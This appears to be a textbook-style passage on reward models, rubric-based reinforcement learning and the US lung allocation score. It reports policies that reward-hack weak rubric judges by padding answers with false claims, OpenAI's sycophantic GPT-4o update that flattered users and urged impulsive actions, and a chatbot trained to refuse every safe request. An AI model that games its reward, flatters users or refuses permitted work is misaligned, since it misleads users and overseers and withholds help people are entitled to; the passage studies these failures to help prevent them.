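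Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers. They prove a lower limit on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The limit scales as the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the limit ten times as long. They also prove that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly. An almost completely inaccurate reward model can train the same policy quickly if it gives its highest score, by a wide margin, to an answer that is in fact very good. This second proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer.

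They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used another reward model in place of the true reward so that they could measure real progress. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons, some between the policy's own answers and some between answers from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards while keeping the order. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

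| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from each source | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| All comparisons from UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

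The perfectly accurate reward model with small gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one learned reward model worked better than the true reward itself. If training continued long enough, progress with a learned reward model levelled off sooner than with the true reward, and could reverse because of reward hacking.

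After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy does harm, because the correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be both accurate and slow. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94.

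The result is about speed, so it matters most when training is short. Developers do often keep it short, partly to avoid reward hacking.

The size of the gaps doesn't matter if the developer skips training and uses the reward model only to choose among answers, because the choice depends only on the order of the scores. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

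A small N also protects against rare mistakes. In the example with the string of nonsense, the reward model picks the string whenever it appears. The chance that it appears is 0.16 per cent among 16 answers and 63 per cent among 10,000.

### How well a benchmark predicts results

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness. It has 1,865 prompts in six categories: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In most categories, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing is right 25 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when there are only two answers.

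On RewardBench 2, where a model must rate the correct answer above three wrong ones, leading reward models scored about 20 points or more below their results on the original RewardBench, which used pairs. The change in format alone could account for much of the drop. A reward model that gets each pair right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would beat all three wrong answers only 73 per cent of the time. The new prompts were also designed to be harder.

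The category for questions with several right answers partly measures the gaps between scores. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" should get similar scores, and both should score well above any wrong answer. A reward model that strongly prefers "red" would train a policy to say "red" every time.

To test best-of-N sampling, Malik and colleagues had one language model write 16 answers to each prompt in seven standard tests. Each of 113 reward models then chose among the answers. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

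The training results were less clear-cut, because the benchmark could identify a poor reward model but not the best of the decent ones. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, was trained separately with each of 17 reward models. Weak reward models produced weaker policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, averaging around 60.

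Some of the top-scoring reward models were among the worst for training. Their developers had built them from a different starting model than the policy's. In one case, the policy's results dropped sharply even though the reward model came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares the base model Llama 3.1 8B with the Tulu policy and differs only in later training. Results also dropped, though by less, when the reward model had learned from comparisons on different prompts from those used to train the policy.

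Malik and colleagues tried a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the reward model itself. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another.

### When a wrong score helps

Accuracy also counts every wrong ordering equally, but Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some errors make no difference to training and others speed it up.

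Suppose the best answer to a prompt has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and all the others have −1. The policy writes the best answer 0.1 per cent of the time and the mediocre one 10 per cent of the time, so its average reward is about −0.82. Training pushes up each of these two answers in proportion to its probability times the gap between its reward and the average. That is 0.001 × 1.82, or 0.0018, for the best answer and 0.1 × 1.62, or 0.16, for the mediocre one, which is almost 90 times as strong. The policy shifts towards the mediocre answer, its average reward approaches 0.8, and the best answer becomes rarer. Training can then stall for a very long time.

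If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer scores above the average, and the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best answer starts out rare enough. The proof covers a simple policy in which raising one answer's score doesn't affect the others. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning the mediocre answer may help the policy learn the best one.

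Two kinds of error in a reward model's scores are usually harmless. The first is a wrong score that is still below the policy's average score, because training makes a low-scoring answer less likely. The exception is an excellent answer that gets a low score. The second is a wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never writes.

The second kind is compatible with the example of the string of nonsense because the theorem covers only a limited amount of training. The longer training continues, the rarer the answer has to be at the start for the error to stay harmless. An answer with a false top score can therefore come to dominate the model's outputs in a long run even if it has no effect in a short one.

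The clearly harmful errors are high scores for bad answers. A middling score for a bad answer can also do harm if the policy writes that answer often, because training may stall on it as it does on a mediocre answer.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to adjust the accuracy measure so that it doesn't count an error when every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and checked how well the original and adjusted measures predicted the resulting gains in true reward. The adjusted measure was usually the better predictor, but its correlation with the gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. It remains much harder to predict how well a reward model will train a policy than how well it will choose among 16 answers.

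The same analysis applies to rewards that a program calculates by checking an answer. The researchers trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting with a verb and meeting some other condition. When one instruction was much easier at first, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while giving a point only for following both could lead it to learn both. But in some other runs, half points worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

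### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

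OpenAI published two accounts that week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update was trained and why the checks missed it.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

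An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 1, the flattering answer gets the higher total score when user ratings have a weight above 0.5. The primary signal still ranks the frank answer first, so testing that signal alone would not reveal the problem.

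The update did well on most of OpenAI's checks. It generally scored well on the standard evaluations, including those of behaviour. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. But those tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. They measure much the same thing as the new reward signal, so they were unlikely to reveal that the signal was misleading.

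OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the evaluations it required before a release measured sycophancy. Its safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users.

The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who had talked to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive test results over these impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

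OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the new signal. OpenAI says only that user ratings probably amplified the problem. It adds that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

After restoring the old version, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It said it would revise its training methods and the model's system prompt, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates before release and to rely more on hands-on testing. It committed to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. A tester's objection can therefore stop a release over a fault that nobody has written a test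 for.

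## Rule-based rewards and rubrics for language models

A reward model scores an answer without explaining the score. Some developers therefore start by writing a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria in ordinary words. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the sum of their weights. The delivery robot's score is also a weighted sum, but a rubric's features are judgements about text.

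People can read and edit a rubric, so it is easier to inspect than a neural network. But the language model that applies it can make mistakes, and the rubric can leave things out.

### OpenAI's rules for refusals

OpenAI used written rules to control which requests a chatbot refuses and how it words the refusal. Mu, Helyar and colleagues describe this work in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They wanted the chatbot to refuse a request for malware with a short apology and no lecture. They also wanted it to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

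Mu and colleagues first trained a reward model on human comparisons, and the resulting chatbot refused every safe request in their evaluation. Safety comparisons made up only 1 per cent of the reward model's training data. A third of the data for safe requests included a refusal as a bad example, and refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. The reward model therefore scored refusing a safe request almost as high as answering it. They fixed this by adding refusals as bad answers to safe requests, and used the corrected version as a baseline.

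Their alternative keeps a reward model trained only on helpfulness and adds a second score based on propositions. A proposition is a true-or-false statement about an answer, such as "the response contains a short apology". A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The researchers found that language models judge single propositions more accurately than they rate an answer against a whole policy. They labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions. The largest grader was right about 94 per cent of the time and the smallest 44 per cent.

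Rules then use the propositions to rank responses. In a simplified version, if the chatbot should refuse a request, a refusal that doesn't judge the user is ideal, a judgmental refusal is less good, and complying is unacceptable. If the request is safe, complying is ideal and refusing is unacceptable.

The last step is to find weights that put answers in this order. The total reward is

R = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + … + wₙφₙ,

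where φᵢ is the probability that proposition i is true. The weights minimise the average, over pairs of ranked answers, of

max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)).

This penalty is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1.

### A version with three propositions

Suppose a user asks for malware and the helpfulness reward model, which knows nothing about safety, likes the answer that supplies it.

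| Answer | Refuses | Judges the user | Gives malware | Helpfulness score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.75 |
| The malware | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |

Let r, j and m be the weights of the three propositions. The short refusal scores at least 1 higher than the lecture if j ≤ −1.5, and the lecture scores at least 1 higher than the malware if r + j − m ≥ 3. Comparing the short refusal with the malware adds no further condition, because the first two already put them at least 2 apart. The smallest weights that meet both conditions are r = 2.25, j = −1.5 and m = −2.25, which give the totals in the table.

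Suppose the chatbot apologises, says it can't help, and then supplies the malware anyway. If the helpfulness score is still 3, the total is 3 + 2.25 − 2.25 = 3, which is higher than the ideal refusal's. The weights ranked every test pair correctly, but no pair included an answer that both refused and complied. Ranking the short refusal above this answer requires m to be below −2.5.

Mu and colleagues' full version has some protection against this. It has five ranks and uses the probability of each as an extra feature. The lowest rank covers any answer that contains disallowed content, whatever else the answer contains.

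The size of the weights also matters, because the weights have to outweigh the helpfulness score. In one experiment, the researchers set the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for disallowed content. The trained chatbot refused in the ideal style only 2.9 per cent of the time. Multiplying the weights by ten raised this to 67.5 per cent, and fitting the weights raised it to 76.7 per cent.

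### Checking the reward before training

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request the chatbot should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with disallowed content. They checked the fitted reward on held-out prompts before training a chatbot on it. The error rate was the share of comparisons in which a flawed answer scored above the ideal one.

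With the largest grader, the error rate was 0.3 per cent for plain refusals, 0.5 per cent for the gentler refusals meant for people at risk of self-harm, and 1.5 per cent for safe requests. With the smallest grader, the rates were 5, 23 and 33 per cent. About 300 prompts per category were enough to fit the weights well.

This check was partly circular because the researchers had used the same propositions to filter the generated answers, discarding those that didn't seem to have the intended traits. An answer that the grader misread could therefore drop out of the test. The check shows that the weights reproduce the ranking on clear examples, but not that they will do so on whatever a chatbot writes during training.

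After training, members of the team judged answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

| Training data | Avoided unsafe content | Didn't refuse safe requests | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based reward avoided most of the needless refusals that the human comparisons caused. Its lead over helpfulness training alone is only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The benefit is clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, passed 85.7 per cent of answers after helpfulness training alone, 95.2 per cent with the rule-based reward and 98.8 per cent with human comparisons. The rule-based reward therefore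 led to fewer refusals than human comparisons, but its answers were somewhat less safe.

### Learning criteria from 70 pairs

A good refusal is fairly easy to break into yes-or-no questions, but Mu and colleagues expect a good essay to be harder because its qualities are more subjective. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to find the criteria from pairs of ranked answers, a method first called Auto-Rubric.

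For each pair of answers, the language model generates criteria that could explain why one is better. A judge, also a language model, then compares the answers using these criteria. The criteria pass if the judge picks the originally preferred answer. Otherwise, the first model revises them and the judge compares the answers again, up to ten times.

Criteria from different pairs often overlap, so the program represents the meaning of each one as a vector and builds a shorter list by repeatedly adding the criterion that most increases the list's variety. It processed the pairs in batches of ten and stopped after 70 pairs, because new criteria no longer added variety. This left about 60 criteria, which it grouped under five headings.

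Xie and colleagues tested the criteria on four benchmarks of held-out comparisons, including RewardBench 2.

| Judge or reward model | RewardBench 2 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no criteria | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, general judging instructions from the Arena-Hard benchmark | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, learned criteria | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, a trained reward model | 78.2% | 82.0% |
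| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, a trained reward model | 86.5% | 90.9% |

The paper emphasises that a judge using 70 pairs beat the Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B, which learned from 26 million. But the other Skywork model did much better than either. The comparison also leaves out what Qwen3-8B had learned before it saw any of the pairs. It was already right on 74.4 per cent of RewardBench 2 with no criteria, and general instructions written for another benchmark produced more than two-thirds of the improvement. The 70 pairs therefore adjusted a reward function that the judge already had.

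Reproducing one preference is a weak test of a criterion. If the preferred answer is both longer and more accurate, "gives more detail" and "makes no false claims" both reproduce the preference. With a larger judge, checking the criteria against the preferences raised accuracy from 85.8 to 88.1 per cent on the RM-Bench benchmark, but only from 82.0 to 82.3 per cent on RewardBench 2.

Accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor guide to how well a reward will train a policy. Xie and colleagues also used their judge to label pairs for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The trained model's style-adjusted win rate on Arena-Hard was 57.0 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for one trained on labels from a Skywork model. They took the Skywork result from another paper, so other differences in training may have contributed to the gap. The labels were also fixed before training, so the policy had little chance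 to find answers that the judge would overrate.

### When the judge is wrong

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers throughout training, and a judge scores each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows two ways for the score to rise while the answers get worse. The judge can wrongly decide that an answer meets a criterion, or the rubric can lack a criterion that matters.

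Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge model marked as met. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger one, in others. To find the judges' mistakes, they gave the same answers and rubrics to a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. When a judge marked a criterion as met, they counted that as a mistake only if all three panel models disagreed.

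GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave the untrained model's medical answers credit on about 10 per cent of all criteria, measured against the panel's majority. During training, the whole panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that each new version of the policy had just started to get credit for. This share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and didn't rise. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited GPT-4o-mini in the same way.

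Most of the judge's mistakes were of three kinds, which were about equally common. It gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, such as those that gave fewer than the three items required. It credited claims that an answer implied but never stated. It also accepted answers that were on topic but didn't make the required point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions.

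Results were similar on HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 training steps, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

The training score kept rising almost to the end, so developers couldn't use it to stop training when the panel's score peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't need a panel. They show the policy the rubric, let it write an answer, and measure how much less likely it would have been to write that answer without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

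### When the rubric is incomplete

A better judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it judged without the rubric.

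The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities, again without the rubric.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain this. They came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms of a disease or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Criteria that reward being correct or leaving something out carried only 8.6 per cent. Listing the facts a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way an answer could be misleading or bloated.

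Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each. Nine each require a particular fact, and the tenth requires that the answer make no false statements. A short, accurate answer that includes three of the facts scores 4 out of 10. A long answer that includes seven of them and makes five false statements scores 7. The five false statements lower its score by one point in total, and a sixth would not lower it further.

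After training, the model met 42.5 per cent of the criteria about what to include, up from 27.6 per cent, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and made more factual claims, including more false ones. Answers that met more of the criteria about what to include tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false stayed about the same, so the model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it said more.

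This evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model on rebalanced rubrics, which would test the explanation directly, and they trained only one policy in each setting. The drop in overall rating also varied with the training judge. In medicine, it was 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it was 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

On HealthBench, where 76 per cent of the rubric weight rewards including something, the conflict was weaker. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained model on 68 per cent of prompts when it had the rubric, and the original model on 57 per cent when it didn't. A more balanced rubric may explain part of this. But the overall rating without a rubric also fell less, by 0.24 points compared with 1.02, and the rubrics' balance can't have affected that rating. The difference in prompts probably contributed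 too.

### Are judges without a rubric a sound standard?

The claim that training made the answers worse overall depends on the panel's judgement without a rubric. There are some reasons to trust that judgement. The panel's three models come from different companies, and each preferred the original model on 68 to 73 per cent of prompts. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, so any preference for the first answer would cancel out.

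However, the researchers gave the judges definitions of five qualities, including conciseness, and told them to pay special attention to factual errors. They also told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which closely matches the difference between the trained model and the original. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but the researchers chose it, and it may have increased the panel's preference for the original.

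Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with medical and science experts, but only on whether an answer met a single criterion. The panel matched the experts about as well as human experts match each other on similar tasks. This gives little evidence about whether its overall preferences match those of doctors or patients.

On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B improved from 0.214 to 0.316 under the doctors' rubrics, but the panel rated its answers slightly worse than the original model's. The doctors' rubrics also mostly reward answers for including things, so they could have the same fault.

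The best-supported finding is that training made the answers longer and added false claims. The 78.4 per cent figure is less certain because it depends on how much the reader values completeness. Doctors and patients could settle this by comparing the answers, but the study didn't ask them to.

### Adding criteria during training

One remedy is to keep extending the rubric as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called OnlineRubrics. At each training step, a language model compares eight pairs of answers to a prompt, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It turns the differences it finds that the rubric doesn't cover into about eight new weighted criteria.

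In their example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant remark about solubility. The rubric gives both full marks, but comparing them suggests a criterion that would distinguish them.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with human-written rubrics, then with those rubrics plus the new criteria. The table shows the version that compares the current policy with the policy from the previous step.

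| Test | Human-written rubric only | With OnlineRubrics |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 46.4% | 55.0% |
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 28.0% | 30.4% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 52.4% | 56.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond, hard science questions | 36.2% | 38.1% |

Adjusting for length shrinks the AlpacaEval gain from 8.6 points to 2.4, over an adjusted score of 28.2 for the untrained model. Most of the original gain may therefore come from longer answers.

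Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in a training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding those criteria tightens the bound. But the method can only find criteria on which two answers differ. If the current and earlier policies make the same false claim, comparing them doesn't reveal it, just as the delivery robot's checks revealed nothing about water when a litre was spilled in both outcomes.

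### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor, described in *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), looks for gaps in a rubric before training starts. A language model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault. For example, if a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. If a judge confirms both the full marks and the fault, another model revises the rubric. The program accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer approves. It repeats this process for up to seven rounds.

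Like choosing questions by information gain, this method concentrates effort on cases that expose a weakness in the current reward. It raised average accuracy on nine sets of held-out comparisons from 70.1 to 77.1 per cent, while the best alternative reached 74.0. Describing possible faults without writing the bad answers reached only 71.7 per cent, and writing answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate faults reached 72.8. The rubrics hardly grew, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than additional ones.

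Yang and colleagues then trained three policies on the repaired rubrics. In 13 of 15 comparisons, these policies had better results than any trained on rubrics generated in other ways. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.9 to 33.6 per cent, compared with 32.4 for the best alternative. Yang and colleagues describe these results as indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because they didn't track whether the policies' rubric scores and true quality diverged during training.

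A repair may also be too weak, because it has to lower the bad answer's score but not below that of a good answer. If a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, an answer that fails only the new one still scores 0.8. An honest answer that omits two of the requested facts scores 0.6, so training would still favour the bad answer. The program can also fix only the faults that its attacker finds and its judge detects.

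### Dropping criteria at random

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, view reward hacking as overfitting to one rubric out of the many that could suit a prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scores answers on a random part of the rubric at each training step to reduce this overfitting, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't earn a reward every time. Within a step, it uses the same criteria for all answers to the same prompt, which keeps their scores comparable.

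The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, score them on other benchmarks. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, both at their peak and averaged over the last 200 of 600 steps.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
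| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, stopping at the peak without dropout would have given 67.5, whereas both models trained with dropout had fallen to about 53 by step 600. Dropout is still useful to a developer who can't tell when the peak comes, and it requires no extra judging.

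It can't fill a gap in the rubric, because it uses only criteria that the rubric already contains. The experiments would also show little about such gaps. The stronger judge scored answers against the benchmarks' own rubrics, so a fault that those rubrics don't mention would not have lowered an answer's score.

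## The US lung allocation score

On March 9, 2023, the United States began ranking people who need a lung transplant by a weighted sum called the Composite Allocation Score. Simulations had predicted that people with blood type O would receive more transplants under the new score, but they received fewer. The designers had given blood type too few points, and a programming error in the simulation hid the effect. This wasn't reward hacking, because no learning system was optimizing the score.

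The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the national rules for sharing organs. Its Lung Transplantation Committee designed the score with staff from UNOS, the organisation that ran the network. A separate body, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), ran the simulations.

### How the score works

For each donor, a computer removes the candidates who can't safely accept the lungs and ranks the rest by score. *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) lists the maximum points each attribute can add.

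| Attribute | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Medical urgency (short expected survival over the next year without a transplant) | 25 |
| Expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Having been a living organ donor | 5 |
| Blood type | 5 |
| Sensitisation (having antibodies that rule out many donors) | 5 |
| Height | 5 |
| Closeness to the donor hospital and cost of travel | 10 |

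Blood type, sensitisation and height make up a group called candidate biology, which gives candidates points for traits that make a suitable donor hard to find. People with type O can accept lungs only from type O donors, which rules out 50 per cent of donors. Type B rules out 38 per cent, type A 14 per cent and type AB none.

The score converts the share of donors ruled out, x, into a rating between 0 and 1 using the curve (100ˣ − 1)/99. For type O, x is 0.5, so the rating is only 0.091. Multiplying by the weight of 5 gives 0.455 points, and no blood type could earn as much as half a point.

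The old system generally offered lungs to candidates with the donor's blood type before other compatible candidates. The new one dropped that rule so that a very ill type A candidate could get type O lungs ahead of a healthier type O candidate. Type O candidates now had to compete with candidates of every blood type for the only lungs they could accept, and they received less than half a point to help them.

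### Turning comparisons into weights

UNOS staff first estimated the weights implied by the old rules, using data from thousands of past matches. They then used the analytic hierarchy process to help the committee and the public reconsider what UNOS calls value judgements. In this process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, people compare two attributes at a time and say which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme difference).

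Suppose a committee member says that urgency and survival after a transplant are equally important, that urgency is 8 times as important as closeness, and that survival is 4 times as important as closeness. Each row of the table compares one attribute with all three.

| | Urgency | Survival | Closeness | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2.00 | 51% |
| Survival | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.59 | 41% |
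| Closeness | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.31 | 8% |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three numbers in a row. Each weight is a row's geometric mean divided by the total of the three means, 3.90. With more attributes, the standard method uses the principal eigenvector of the table, which for three attributes gives the same weights as this calculation.

The member called urgency and survival equally important, but urgency gets more weight because the member's answers are inconsistent. Two equally important attributes should outweigh closeness by the same factor, and in these answers they don't, so the method finds a compromise. Some committee members were similarly surprised when the combined result gave urgency about twice the weight of survival, since they had tried to weight the two equally.

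Nearly 200 people took part in the public exercise in 2020. Of these, 44 per cent worked at transplant hospitals and 31 per cent were patients, family members or donors. They compared attributes in general, with no amounts given. It's hard to say whether urgency matters more than distance without knowing how many days and miles are at stake.

OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2020) for October 21 reports that the committee's own answers implied that one day less of expected survival was worth as much as being 47 nautical miles closer to the donor, compared with 1.2 miles under the old rules. One member found the implications for distance unsettling and said they would have answered differently if they had seen numbers. UNOS had considered asking people to choose between detailed scenarios but decided that this works less well with patients.

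The committee treated the results as a starting point. Its last exercise gave urgency 29 per cent of the weight and survival 13, but the final score gives each 25. The exercise provided almost no guidance on blood type, because participants compared candidate biology as a whole, rather than blood type alone, with other attributes.

### A curve chosen for other patients

The committee wanted a steep curve mainly to help highly sensitised candidates, some of whom can accept almost no donors. Type O candidates would have earned 2.5 of the 5 points on a straight line. The steep curve cut this to 0.455.

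The committee knew about this side effect. On October 23, 2020, OPTN recorded a warning that such a curve would remove some of the priority for types B and O. Members voted 13 to 1 to put blood type on a separate scale from sensitisation. But on November 19, staff recommended a single scale, because blood type, sensitisation and height all measure how many donors a candidate can accept. A member raised the concern again. According to OPTN, the committee agreed to try the steep curve for all three in the first simulation, and staff said it could adjust the weights if blood type's was too low.

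This was a reasonable plan, but it depended on the simulation being right about blood type.

### What the simulation predicted

*Continuous distribution simulations for lung transplant* (Wey, Miller and colleagues, 2021) compared the old rules with six versions of the new score. It used a simulation of candidates and donors from 2018 and 2019 to predict who would receive lungs under each. The table shows the predictions for the version that the network adopted. Rates are transplants per year of waiting.

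| Blood type | Transplant rate, old rules | Transplant rate, new score | Waiting list deaths, old rules | Waiting list deaths, new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 1.54 | 1.85 | 237 | 119 |
| A | 2.05 | 1.38 | 125 | 99 |
| B | 1.84 | 1.43 | 47 | 26 |
| AB | 2.52 | 1.62 | 26 | 17 |

An earlier round had also predicted more transplants for type O, so the committee worried about creating a new imbalance in type O's favour. That was partly why it kept candidate biology at 15 points, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2021) for March 31.

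The predictions were wrong because the simulation let candidates receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so simulated type O candidates received lungs that their bodies would have rejected. Wey and colleagues ran each version ten times, and the rate for type O stayed between 1.81 and 1.89, but every run had the same error.

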